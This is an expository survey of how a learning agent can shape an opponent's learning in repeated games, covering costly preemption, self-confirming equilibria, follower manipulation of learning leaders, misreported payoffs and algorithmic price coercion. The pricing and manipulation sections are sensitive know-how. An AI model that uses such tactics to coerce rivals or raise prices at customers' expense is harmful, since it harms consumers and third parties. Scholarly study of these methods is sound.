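If the opponent can see whether the agent is equipped and knows its own payoffs, it holds back against an equipped agent even in the first round, because it gets 3 by holding back and 0 by advancing. The agent then gets 3 in that round, compared with 2 if it had stayed unequipped. Backward induction therefore gives equipping as the agent's best move within the round. The agent influences the opponent's choice without having to change what the opponent has learned.

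An opponent that does not know its own payoffs in advance has to learn how to respond to each move it sees. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study repeated games in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. When the follower observes only its own payoffs, it treats each leader move as a separate bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs are unknown. It chooses its responses with the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which adds a bonus to the estimated payoffs of rarely tried options. Yu and Chen show that, with high probability, the follower's total loss relative to always best responding grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever algorithm the leader uses. The leader therefore controls which moves the follower learns to respond to, but cannot make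 it keep responding badly to them.

What the opponent observes after the round also matters, because when it holds back in the original tree, it cannot tell whether the agent would have preempted or allowed an advance. Reputation models have the same problem. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) note in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that their main result needs modification when players do not move simultaneously, because different strategies of the patient player can look identical to others.

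### Deterring an opponent and attracting one

The agent in the example wants to keep the opponent away from a branch of the tree. Drawing an opponent towards a branch is harder, because the opponent has to visit the branch to find out that it has improved.

In each round of this example, a buyer decides whether to buy from a seller, who then supplies a good or a bad product. The buyer gets 3 from a good product, 0 from a bad one and 1 from keeping its money. The seller earns 2 by supplying a good product, 3 by supplying a bad one and nothing without a sale. These numbers are also invented. The buyer has a step size of 0.1 and values buying at 3, because the product used to be good.

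The seller starts supplying bad products. After 11 of them, the buyer's estimate has fallen to 0.94 and the buyer stops buying. The seller then goes back to good products. One purchase would raise the estimate to 1.15 and the buyer would resume buying, but a buyer that does not explore will never make that purchase.

Exploration helps, but slowly. If the buyer moves at random in a tenth of rounds, it makes a purchase about once in 20 rounds. Suppose the seller waits through ten of these purchases before improving its product. The buyer's estimate has then fallen to 0.33, and it takes three good purchases to bring it back above 1. The seller gives up only 1 on each of the three, but they take about 60 rounds, mostly because the buyer so rarely tries again.

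The deterred opponent in the original tree is just as close to switching to Advance. Its estimate for Advance is 2.916, and one round in which the agent allowed the advance would raise this to 3.02, above its estimate for Hold back. The lack of new evidence helps the agent here but hurts the seller in the other game.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. They use it to explain why people and organisations can appear averse to risk or change without being so. A learner that returns to options it likes and avoids options it dislikes will correct an estimate that is too high, but not one that is too low. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners who merely choose a disliked option less often, such as a buyer who explores occasionally.

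A follower can also deter a leader from its best move by accident. Yu and Chen prove that if both players use UCB, the leader may never settle on its best move, and its losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The follower is still learning when the leader first tries its moves, and a poor response from the follower can make a good move look bad. Their remedy is to make the leader explore more.

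The seller can also win back the buyer by changing something the buyer sees before choosing. A buyer who has stopped buying at the usual price may accept a visible discount in the same round, and would then discover the better product. If the seller only raises the quality, the buyer has no way to notice without buying.

### Beliefs that play never tests

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes a state in which players' beliefs must be correct only along the path they actually follow, so they can be wrong about what would happen elsewhere in the game tree. Their own choices keep them from discovering these mistakes, because if the same equilibrium occurs in every round, they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs. A Nash equilibrium instead requires players to be right about each other's strategies everywhere in the tree.

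Suppose that after the opponent has switched to Hold back, the agent drops its plan to preempt and would allow an advance. The opponent's estimate for Advance is still 2.916. An opponent that reasoned about the agent's behaviour would have the same estimate if it expected the agent to preempt about 27 percent of the time. But the agent would now never preempt, so advancing would give the opponent 4. Allow with Hold back is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the opponent could gain 1 by advancing. Play can stay there as long as the opponent doesn't explore, and the agent gets 4 per round whether or not it would still carry out its threat.

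The path in this case is the same as in the Nash equilibrium where the agent does plan to preempt. Levine and Fudenberg also look for conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium always leads to the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of their theorems about these conditions and proves a version with a stricter condition on beliefs.

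*Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) compares two kinds of mistake about untried choices. A policymaker who wrongly expects a new policy to work will introduce it and see evidence of the mistake in the results. But a player who wrongly expects an alternative to be bad will avoid it, so play may never leave a bad self-confirming equilibrium. An agent that wants to deter an opponent from taking a branch should therefore make the opponent too pessimistic about that branch. If the agent instead made the opponent too optimistic about Hold back, the opponent would discover the error by holding back.

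### Costly moves as experiments

A player can correct a false belief by experimenting, and a patient player has reason to give up some immediate payoff to do so. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, study what happens when all players experiment rationally. Their model has a large population for each role in the game. Players meet at random without knowing whom they face, learn from what they see, and are eventually replaced by newcomers. Clark and colleagues call a pattern of play patiently stable if it can persist as players become very long-lived and very patient.

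In one of the games, player 1 can stay out or enter through In1 or In2. If player 1 enters, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing which one player 1 chose. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| Player 2's plan | Player 1 stays out | Player 1 enters by In1 | Player 1 enters by In2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | (2, 1) |
| R | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−5, −1) |

Out strictly dominates In1, because player 1 gets 0 by staying out and −1 from In1 whatever player 2 does. A player who knew how others behave would never choose In1, but a newcomer has to enter to find out whether player 2 tends to choose L or R. Both ways of entering reveal player 2's choice. If the newcomer thinks the probability of L is below 4/7, In1 has a higher expected payoff than the other way of entering, so it is the better way to learn this.

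R is the best response to In1, and L is the best response to In2. If most of those who enter are experimenting with In1, player 2 correctly learns to choose R, and player 1 learns to stay out. Clark and colleagues prove that Out with R is patiently stable. Forward induction, a common principle in game theory, would exclude this outcome. By that reasoning, player 2 should infer that anyone who enters chose In2, because In1 is dominated, and should respond with L. This inference fails when players make dominated moves to gather information.

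Player 1 in this model accepts a loss to learn about others. Any effect on what player 2 learns is accidental, because a player who meets strangers has no reason to teach them. Player 1 would have a reason if the same two players met repeatedly. Suppose player 2 is a Q-learner with a step size of 0.1 that values R at 1 and has not yet tried L, which it values at 0. If player 1 chooses In2 every time, player 2 gets −1 from R and switches to L after seven rounds. Player 1 has then lost 35 compared with staying out, but it gains 2 in each later round and is ahead after 18 of them. Player 1 needs to teach player 2 this way only because player 2 cannot see how player 1 entered. If player 2 could see this and knew its own payoffs, it would respond to In2 with L in the first round.

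Players have little reason to experiment at nodes that are rarely reached. Clark and colleagues discuss a game in which three players take turns to drop or pass. Dropping ends the game and gives 1 to the player who drops and 0 to the others, while everyone gets 2 if all three pass. Backward induction predicts that all three will pass, but it is also patiently stable for the first two players to drop. The second player seldom gets a turn, so it has little reason to find out what the third would do and never learns that the third would pass. The third player is in the same position as the seller with the improved product.

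The result changes if the players choose complete plans at the same time and see each other's plans afterwards. Then only the outcome in which all three pass is patiently stable, because the second player learns what the third would do without having to test it. Similarly, an opponent that could read the agent's plan after each round would discover that the agent had dropped its threat, even while the opponent was holding back. An agent that did intend to preempt would benefit, because the opponent could learn this without a demonstration.

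A lack of data can even preserve a response to a move that nobody makes. In another three-player game, the last player's threatening response makes sense only against a move that the second player never chooses, even as an experiment. The last player gets evidence of this only when the first two experiment in the same round. Most players in the last role never see that, so they keep their initial belief, and the threat continues to deter the others.

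### A second mover that manipulates the first

Yu and Chen's main result closely resembles the tactic in the example. Their leader, which learns from its payoffs, corresponds to the opponent in the example, and their follower corresponds to the agent. The follower can respond badly to some of the leader's moves to make the leader abandon them.

Their example has the following average payoffs, with the leader's first.

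| Leader's move | Follower responds with *b*₁ | Follower responds with *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.05) |
| *a*₂ | (0.2, 1) | (0.3, 0.1) |

The follower's best response to either move is *b*₁. If it always played *b*₁, the leader would learn that *a*₁ gives it 0.3 and *a*₂ gives it 0.2, and would choose *a*₁, leaving the follower with 0.1. If the follower instead responds to *a*₁ with *b*₂, its own payoff falls by 0.05, but the leader's payoff from *a*₁ falls to 0.1. The leader now does better with *a*₂, and the follower gets 1. The gain of 0.9 in one later round offsets the loss from 18 such responses.

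More generally, the follower chooses a response *F*(*a*) to every leader move *a*, and has a target move *a*′ to which it responds with *b*′. Yu and Chen call this a qualified manipulation if

$$\mu_l(a',b') > \max_{a\neq a'} \mu_l(a,F(a)), \qquad b'=F(a')$$

Here μₗ is the leader's average payoff. The target must give the leader a higher payoff than any other move, given the follower's responses. The leader will then settle on the target if it uses a no-regret algorithm, which makes its average payoff approach that of its best fixed move.

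Preempting in the example tree meets this condition, because Advance gives the opponent 0 if the agent preempts, while the target, Hold back, gives it 3. The requirement in the earlier formula that *p* be lower than *H* is the same condition for an opponent that has only one move to abandon and an accurate estimate of the other.

Yu and Chen also give a procedure for finding the best manipulation. The follower starts with the outcome it likes most and plans to answer every other leader move with the response that is worst for the leader. If the condition holds, this plan is its strategy; otherwise it tries the next-best outcome. In the example tree, the agent would succeed on the first attempt.

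The procedure maximises the follower's average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds, so the payoff lost while teaching the leader does not affect that average. An agent with limited time might do better with a milder response that loses less payoff per round. But a harsher response lowers the leader's estimate faster, so the response that loses the least per round may not lose the least in total.

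To use the procedure, the follower must know the leader's payoffs or learn them from noisy observations. Yu and Chen argue that a follower that sees only its own payoffs cannot manipulate the leader and should best respond. This claim seems too strong, because a follower could try different responses and watch which moves the leader gives up, which would reveal something about the leader's payoffs.

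Yu and Chen tested the manipulation on a synthetic game with five moves per player and random average payoffs between 0 and 1. A follower that knew both players' payoffs earned about 0.22 more per round by manipulating than by best responding. When the follower had to learn the payoffs during play, its advantage was about 0.3. They ran each experiment five times, so the results confirm that the method can work but are weak evidence of how large the gain usually is. They also prove that play converges to the follower's preferred outcome when the opponent uses either of two learning algorithms.

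### Misreporting payoffs in a game tree

A follower can achieve a similar effect by misleading the leader about its own payoffs. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) models this in two stages. The follower first reports a payoff for every ending of the tree, truthfully or not. The leader then commits to the strategy that would be best for it if the report were accurate. The leader is again the misled player, but it can move anywhere in the tree. In one of the paper's examples, the follower raises its true payoff from 3 to 4 by misreporting.

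If the leader can commit only to a deterministic strategy, the follower can bring about any ending that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. In the example tree, the opponent is the leader, and its maximin payoff is 3. Only Hold back and the ending after Take give the opponent at least 3, and the agent prefers Hold back. The agent could report that preempting is worth 3 to it instead of 1. Allowing an advance gives the agent at most 2, so the opponent would then expect it to preempt every advance and would hold back.

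Letting the leader randomise complicates the conditions but does not protect the leader. Chen and colleagues show that the follower can gain at least as much from misreporting as against a leader limited to deterministic strategies. The follower can also calculate its best report efficiently in either case.

The report in this model is a simplified version of a learning process in which the leader would infer the follower's payoffs from its behaviour. The follower loses nothing by making the report, whereas an agent that has to act as if it preferred preempting loses 1 each time it preempts. However, an opponent that infers payoffs can predict the agent's moves in parts of the tree where it has never seen the agent act. If it concludes from a few preemptions that the agent values spoiling a market more than sharing one, it may expect the same response at other nodes. A Q-learner with a separate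 estimate for each of its choices would need to experience a preemption after each one.

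## What keeps the agent committed while it is losing

The agent gives up 1 every time it preempts, and an ordinary learner stops making moves that lower its payoff. Suppose the agent is itself a Q-learner that values its two moves by their payoff within the round. It learns to value Allow at 2 and Preempt at 1, so it allows the advance. In later rounds when the opponent holds back, the agent receives 4 without making a move, so neither estimate changes. Even after the tactic has succeeded, the agent would still rate Preempt lower and would allow the next advance.

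The agent will persist if its objective gives enough weight to later rounds. It may also persist because its policy changes slowly or its user has given it a false payoff. The agent also has a reputation to protect if its opponent tries to infer what kind of player it faces.

### How patient the agent has to be

Suppose the agent multiplies a payoff by a discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, for each round that it has to wait. It preempts for *N* rounds and loses *c* in each, compared with allowing the advance. After that it gains *g* in every round. Its discounted gain from the tactic is

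$$-c\,\frac{1-d^N}{1-d} + g\,\frac{d^N}{1-d}$$

which is positive when

$$d^N > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

In the two-firm example, *c* is 1 and *g* is 2, so the right-hand side is 1/3. The discount factor can also stand for the probability that the game continues after each round. The last column gives the average length of a game that continues with exactly the minimum probability.

| Opponent | Costly rounds | Minimum discount factor | Average length of game |
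|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 rounds |
| Step size 0.1 | 3 | 0.69 | 3.3 rounds |
| Step size 0.01 | 29 | 0.963 | 27 rounds |
| Average of all payoffs, 100 earlier rounds at 4 | 34 | 0.968 | 31 rounds |

In the last two rows, the average game is shorter than the teaching phase. With a step size of 0.01, two-thirds of games end before the agent has profited at all. The remaining third last another 27 rounds on average, and the agent gains 2 per round, which is just enough to cover the losses.

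The condition becomes easier to meet as the teaching proceeds. After 20 of the 29 preemptions, a discount factor of 0.89 is enough to justify the remaining nine. An agent that had good reason to start therefore has even better reason to continue, provided that it knows how many preemptions the opponent needs. If it does not know, then however patient it is, it cannot tell whether an opponent that keeps advancing is one preemption away from switching or will never switch.

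Maintaining the opponent's restraint takes less patience than establishing it. Suppose the opponent with a step size of 0.1 has switched and then advances once to explore. If the agent allows this, its payoff is 1 higher in that round, but the opponent learns to advance again in the next. The agent must then preempt and receive 1 instead of 4. Since it loses 3 a round later, the agent should preempt the exploratory advance if its discount factor is above 1/3.

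With a discount factor of 0.9, up to 10 rounds of losses are worthwhile for the agent, and with 0.99, up to 109 are. A high discount factor helps only if the agent's algorithm optimises over many rounds, so that a payoff in one round can change the value of a move in an earlier one. It does not help a learner that treats the end of each round as the end of the game.

### Policies that change more slowly than the opponent

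An agent that considers only the current round can still teach the opponent if it revises its own policy slowly enough. Suppose it values Allow at 2 and mistakenly values Preempt at 2.2, perhaps because spoiling the market used to bring a higher reward. Each preemption moves the estimate for Preempt towards 1. With a step size of 0.1, the agent gives up after two preemptions, when the opponent values Advance at 3.24 and would have switched after one more preemption. With a step size of 0.05, the agent would preempt four times before giving up, but the opponent switches after three.

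This success is fragile. The agent's estimate for Preempt has fallen to 2.03. If the opponent explores by advancing once more, a fourth preemption lowers the estimate to 1.98, and the agent allows every advance from then on. A fixed policy, such as Littman and Stone's Bully, does not change in response to losses.

Slow revision is more useful if the agent judges whole batches of rounds. Suppose it preempts every advance for a set number of rounds, then compares its average payoff with the payoff of 2 it gets from allowing them. Against the opponent with a step size of 0.1, the agent would reject the policy after four rounds, when its average is 1.75, but keep it after five, when its average is 2.2. The longer batch includes enough later payoffs to show the policy's benefit, and the agent doesn't need a model of how the opponent learns.

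A policy is worth less if someone may replace it at any time. Suppose the agent's policy survives each round with probability *r*, and the tactic's losses and gains both stop when the policy is replaced. The agent must then use *dr* instead of *d* in the patience condition. With *d* at 0.99 and 29 losing rounds ahead, *r* must be above 0.973, so the policy must last about 36 rounds on average.

### Fast reactions and slow revisions in pricing

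Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study a firm that reacts quickly to its rival but rarely changes its rule for reacting. The rival sets its price once per period. The firm's algorithm sets an opening price and can change it within the period after observing the rival's price. Each period, the firm remains bound to its current algorithm with some probability. Brown and MacKay measure commitment by multiplying this probability by the firm's discount factor, which gives the same product as *dr* above.

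Their numerical example has two identical firms with no production costs, and demand that falls in a straight line as prices rise.

| What the algorithm provides | Algorithmic firm's price | Rival's price | Algorithmic firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Full commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Instant reaction only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
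| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |

A cartel of the two firms would set both prices at 2, and each firm would earn 1. An algorithmic firm with both speed and commitment earns more than 1 without the rival's agreement. Its algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the algorithm immediately switches to its most profitable reply. The rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14, which earns it about 0.76, the same as it earns by charging 2.15. Brown and MacKay assume that the rival cares only about the current period, so it can neither join a cartel nor hold out for better terms. They find that the same equilibrium exists against a forward-looking rival, although it may then be one of several.

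The tree already gives the agent a speed advantage, because it moves after the opponent within each round, but the agent lacks commitment. It has to resist temptation only when the opponent advances, whereas the pricing firm is tempted when its rival obeys. The demand formula implies that the firm could then cut its price to 1.38 and raise its profit from 1.21 to about 1.4, at least until the rival reacted. When the rival disobeys, undercutting it is the algorithmic firm's best reply and sacrifices no profit. Brown and MacKay come closer to costly preemption in a variant where the algorithm punishes by cutting its price to cost, which here is zero. This harsher threat raises prices further.

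The rival in these calculations understands how the algorithm will react. In an extension, the rival observes only its own prices and profits and keeps moving its price in whichever direction appears to raise profit, a method called gradient learning. The algorithm now charges a fixed fraction of the rival's price. With instant reactions, the best fraction in the linear example is about 0.92. Because the algorithm changes its price in proportion to the rival's, the rival gains few customers by cutting its price and loses few by raising it. The rival learns that its profit peaks at a price of 1.73, whereas the same learning method leads to a price of 1 when both firms use it and set prices simultaneously.

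Brown and MacKay simulated this learning from many starting prices, and it always converged to the algorithmic firm's target. One run, in which the algorithm reacted after 30 percent of the period, took about 20 periods to converge. They contrast this with Q-learning in pricing games, which can need hundreds of thousands of iterations. The simulations assume that the algorithmic firm never changes its rule, even to speed up the rival's learning, and the main ones use a single form of demand. In the linear example with instant reactions, both firms gain at customers' expense, with the learning rival earning about 0.87 compared with 0.75 under ordinary competition.

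*Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, documents that large online retailers change prices at regular intervals, that these intervals differ between firms, and that the faster firms respond quickly to slower ones. This supports the model's assumption that some firms react faster than others, but it is not evidence that any retailer designed its algorithm to coerce a rival.

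### A false payoff for the agent's own learner

The agent's user can also change the payoffs the agent learns from without changing its learning algorithm. Suppose the user reports to the agent a payoff of 2.5 for preempting instead of the actual 1. An agent that considers only the current round will learn to value Preempt at 2.5 and Allow at 2, so it will preempt every advance. Each time, the agent's reported payoff is 0.5 higher than if it had allowed the advance, while the user's actual payoff is 1 lower. After three rounds of this, the opponent with a step size of 0.1 switches, and the user receives 4 per round.

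Any report above 2 has this effect on a single-round learner. An agent that looks several rounds ahead could go wrong if the report exceeded 4, because it would then prefer preempting to having the opponent hold back. It might allow a few advances just to keep the opponent advancing. In either case, if the opponent can't be taught, the agent will go on preempting and record a false profit, so the user has to track the true payoffs separately to detect the failure.

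*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses the incentives for such reports. In its model, each user enters payoffs into a no-regret learner, and the learners then play each other over many rounds. Choosing what to enter is itself a game between the users, which Kolumbus and Nisan call a meta-game. The learners don't try to reward or punish each other. A user who wants to influence the other learner has to predict how both learners will behave and choose a report accordingly.

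Their first example is a simultaneous-move game in which the bottom row pays the row player more than the top row, whatever the column player does. When the learners are given the true payoffs, they settle on an outcome that pays the row player 2. If the row learner's user instead reports one payoff as 5 when it is really 1, the row learner plays each row half the time, and the column learner chooses the left column in only a quarter of rounds. As the reported payoff increases, the column learner chooses left less often, and the row player's true payoff approaches 3.5.

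This works because the false report makes the row player's learner behave like a Stackelberg leader, and the other learner adapts to it. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant strategy always gains from some false report if its Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium and it can misreport enough of its payoffs. They extend the result to other games solvable by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated strategies. The example tree is not one of these games, because the agent's plans lead to the same outcome when the opponent holds back, and so neither strictly dominates the other.

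The other user may lie too. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms that choose how much to produce, each with a true cost of 1/2 per unit. With honest reports, each earns 1/36. If only one firm lies and reports a cost of 3/8, its learner produces more, the other firm's learner responds by producing less, and the lying firm's profit rises to 1/32. But if both firms choose their reports strategically, both report 2/5, both overproduce, and each earns only 1/50. In games of opposed interests, similar to matching pennies, each user can gain by lying alone, but when both choose their best reports, they get the same payoffs as they would by telling the truth.

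In the two-firm tree, the opponent's user could protect its learner by reporting a payoff of 3.5 instead of 0 for being preempted. The learner's estimate for Advance would then never fall below 3, and it would advance forever. The table gives the true payoffs per round once both learners have adapted, with the agent's user first. The table extends the invented example and is not in Kolumbus and Nisan's paper.

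| | Opponent's user tells the truth | Opponent's user reports 3.5 for being preempted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's user tells the truth | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Agent's user reports 2.5 for preempting | (4, 3) | (1, 0) |

The agent's user gains 2 by lying if the opponent's user is honest, but does better to tell the truth if the opponent's user has already made its learner immune. The meta-game has one equilibrium in which only the agent's user lies and another in which only the opponent's user lies. If both lie, the agent preempts in every round and both users get their worst feasible long-run result, much as two Bullies do in chicken. A false payoff keeps the agent committed, but its user benefits only if the opponent can still learn.

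### The chain-store paradox

An opponent that reasons about the agent may treat a preemption as evidence of what kind of player the agent is. Economists study this in reputation models. The classic case is the chain-store game, in which an incumbent firm faces a series of possible entrants. Each entrant decides once whether to enter, and if it does, the incumbent either fights or accommodates it. Later entrants observe what happened. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives these payoffs, where *a* and *b* are positive.

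| What happens | Incumbent's payoff | Entrant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | *a* | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 0 | *b* |

Fighting corresponds to preempting. It costs the incumbent 1, and deterring one later entrant is worth *a*, which Wolitzky takes to be greater than 1. Fighting an early entrant would therefore be worthwhile if it deterred later ones. But if the number of entrants is finite and known, backward induction implies that every entrant enters and the incumbent never fights. The incumbent has no one left to deter when it meets the last entrant, so it accommodates. This means that fighting the second-last entrant can't influence the last one, and the same reasoning extends back to the first.

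Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning, and suggested that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. Wolitzky illustrates the difficulty with a game of 1,000 entrants in which the incumbent has fought the first 100. By backward induction, the next entrant should still enter, even though predictions based on that reasoning have already been wrong 100 times. A Q-learning opponent avoids the paradox because it never reasons back from the end of the game.

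In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, showed that deterrence can also work against fully rational entrants if there is a small probability that the incumbent is a tough type, which always fights. The incumbent's reputation is the probability that entrants assign to its being tough. An ordinary incumbent has a reason to fight early on, because accommodating even once would prove that it is not tough, and every later entrant would then enter. The entrants understand this and stay out until near the end. The number of final rounds in which they may enter depends on the initial reputation but not on the length of the game.

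The same argument applies to the two-firm tree if each opponent cares only about the current round. Such an opponent holds back when it thinks the chance of being preempted is above one quarter. In Wolitzky's formula, the length of the final phase is the logarithm of the initial reputation divided by the logarithm of this threshold. If opponents initially think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent is tough, the result is just under 5, so they hold back until about the last five rounds, whether the game has 50 rounds or 5,000.

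### A payoff bound for a patient player

This resolution depends on choosing the right kind of unusual player, because a small chance that the incumbent always accommodates would deter nobody. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that in simultaneous-move games with patient players, choosing a suitable type can sustain almost any payoffs above those of an equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg obtained a sharper prediction for one patient player who meets a series of short-run opponents. If the opponents give some positive probability to the type that always plays the Stackelberg strategy, the patient player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least close to the Stackelberg payoff, even if the opponents consider many other types possible.

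The proof counts how often the opponents can be surprised. Let μ be the agent's reputation for always preempting. When an opponent advances and the agent preempts, Bayes' rule gives the new reputation as

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mu}{\Pr(\text{Preempt})}$$

where the denominator is the probability of preemption that the opponent expected. The opponent advances only if this probability is at most one quarter, so each preemption multiplies the reputation by at least 4. Starting from one in a thousand, four preemptions raise it to at least 0.256. The next opponent must then expect preemption with at least that probability, and it holds back. If the initial reputation is one in a million, nine preemptions are enough.

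Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, writes the resulting bound on the patient player's average payoff per round as

$$v \ge d^{\kappa}u^* + (1-d^{\kappa})\,u_m$$

Here κ is the maximum number of costly rounds, *u*\* is the Stackelberg payoff and *u*ₘ is the player's lowest possible payoff from following the Stackelberg strategy. In the example, *u*\* is 4 and *u*ₘ is 1, so the bound is 1 + 3*d*^κ. This is more than the agent's payoff of 2 from allowing exactly when *d*^κ is greater than 1/3, which is the patience condition again. With a discount factor of 0.95 and four costly rounds, the agent is guaranteed at least 3.44 per round.

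The agent has a stronger reason to keep preempting when its opponent believes that a tough type preempts every time than when its opponent is a Q-learner. If the agent allows a single advance, the first kind of opponent will conclude that the agent is not tough, and no number of later preemptions can convince it otherwise. With a Q-learner, later preemptions can undo the effect of one allowed advance.

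Levine and Fudenberg's bound can weaken in game trees because an opponent may never see the behaviour that would correct its belief. Wolitzky's general version allows the opponent to choose any confirmed best response, which is a choice that is optimal against some strategy of the patient player that would produce almost the same observations as its true strategy. The bound uses whichever of these choices is worst for the patient player.

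This changes nothing in the two-firm tree. An opponent that wrongly expects the agent to allow an advance will advance, see the preemption and correct its error. Holding back is the only confirmed best response to an agent that always preempts, so the bound remains close to 4. In the earlier seller example, however, a buyer that expects a bad product never finds out otherwise, so the bound falls to 0, although the seller's Stackelberg payoff is 2. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, show that concern for reputation can even harm a long-run player when opponents may decline to take part. This happens if everything the player could do to attract them might also look like the behaviour of a bad type.

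### When persistence fails

An opponent that plays for the long run may not give in as readily. Wolitzky explains that such an opponent might expect harsher punishment as soon as it gives in, and repeated play of the Stackelberg strategy can't disprove this. In the two-firm tree, the opponent has no such reason to resist, because holding back guarantees it 3 whatever the agent does. Under a theorem by Schmidt (1993), which Wolitzky reports, a player in a simultaneous-move game gets its desired payoff if it is much more patient than its opponent and its strategy holds the opponent to the minimum the opponent can guarantee itself.

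If the agent and the opponent are equally patient, each may try to outlast the other. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.95 and each knows how long the other will hold out. The agent loses 1 per round by preempting and gains 2 per round once the opponent gives up, so conflict is worthwhile for it if it lasts at most 21 rounds. The opponent gets 0 instead of 3 per round during the conflict and gains only 1 per round once the agent gives up, so its limit is five rounds. The agent has the advantage here because it loses less during the conflict and gains more if the other side gives up. With other payoffs, the opponent could have the advantage and teach the agent to give up.

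A reputation can also fade after opponents have come to believe it. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) for games in which opponents see only a noisy signal of the long-run player's action. Once opponents are nearly certain of what the player will do, a few deviations hardly change their minds, so the player occasionally deviates for profit. These deviations eventually destroy the reputation. The result applies to reputations for actions the player would rather abandon once the opponent has adapted, such as choosing Up in the Stackelberg matrix game, but not to a reputation for preempting in the tree.

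Finally, the opponent may leave for good. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that Levine and Fudenberg's result relies on the long-run player expecting many more rounds, and argues that reputation may be useless even to a patient player if play can end permanently. In the two-firm example, suppose each preemption carries some risk that the opponent ends all further play, after which the agent gets nothing. Even for a very patient agent, preempting is then worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of teaching the opponent before play ends, because success only doubles its payoff from 2 to 4. If teaching takes three preemptions, the risk must be below about 21 percent each time. If it takes 29, the limit is 2.4 percent, and greater patience does not raise either limit.

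## How a reinforcement-learning agent finds the tactic

Unlike the agent in the examples so far, a reinforcement-learning agent usually starts without a plan to preempt. If it knows how the opponent learns, it can calculate the tactic before the first round. Otherwise, it has to learn from experience that a loss in one round can change what the opponent does in later ones.

### The opponent's estimates as a state

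A reinforcement-learning agent chooses its moves according to the current state, which should contain everything that affects what happens next. In the two-firm example, the state should include the opponent's estimates as well as the agent's position in the tree, because whether the opponent advances again depends on those estimates. The agent can then treat the opponent's learning, which follows fixed rules, as part of the environment and solve an ordinary single-player decision problem.

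Only one estimate changes, because Hold back always gives the opponent 3 and Take always gives it 4. Let *q* be the opponent's estimate for Advance, *p*(*q*) the probability that it advances and *d* the agent's discount factor. The value *V*(*q*) is the most the agent can expect to earn from the current round onwards. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. For an opponent with a step size of 0.1, it is

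$$V(q) = (1-p(q))\,\big[4+dV(q)\big] + p(q)\,\max\big\{\,1+dV(0.9q),\;\; 2+dV(0.9q+0.4)\,\big\}$$

If the opponent holds back, the agent gets 4 and the opponent's estimate does not change. If the opponent advances, the agent picks the better of its two replies, counting both its immediate payoff and the effect on that estimate.

If the opponent never explores, it advances whenever *q* is above 3 and holds back whenever *q* is below 3. The agent can then solve the equation backwards from the point where the opponent has switched to holding back. From there, the agent receives 4 every round, which is worth 40 with a discount factor of 0.9. One preemption earlier, the value is 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37. The table continues this calculation back to the starting estimate of 4 and compares the result with the value of allowing one more advance first.

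| Estimate for Advance | Value of preempting now | Value of allowing once, then preempting |
|---|---|---|
| 3.24 | 37 | 35.3 |
| 3.6 | 34.3 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 31.9 | 30.7 |

Always allowing is worth only 20. Preempting is better at every estimate in the table, so the agent preempts three times and then collects 4 per round. Solving the equation produces the whole tactic, although the equation has no term for teaching or threats.

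A less patient agent has to pay attention to the state. With a discount factor of 0.6, preempting an opponent whose estimate is 4 is worth 4.12, while always allowing is worth 5, so the agent should allow. If the estimate has already fallen to 3.6, perhaps because someone else has preempted the opponent, preempting is worth 5.2 and the agent should preempt. An agent that could see only the opponent's moves could not tell these two opponents apart, because both advance.

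### Planning against a Q-learner

In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin apply this idea to repeated matrix games. Their agent knows the payoffs and the learner's algorithm, including its step size, and sees every move. It can start from the learner's initial estimates and repeat each update itself, so it doesn't need access to the learner's memory. The players move at the same time, so the agent has to choose before it knows what the learner will do, whereas in the tree it can wait to see whether the opponent advances.

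The learner in their model never follows its estimates with complete certainty. It uses a softmax rule, which gives move *b* the probability

$$\sigma(q)(b) = \frac{e^{q(b)/\tau}}{\sum_{b'} e^{q(b')/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how much the learner explores. Arslantas and colleagues set it to 0.01, which makes the learner almost greedy. At that temperature, the opponent in the two-firm example would advance in more than 99 percent of rounds if it valued Advance at 3.05 and Hold back at 3.

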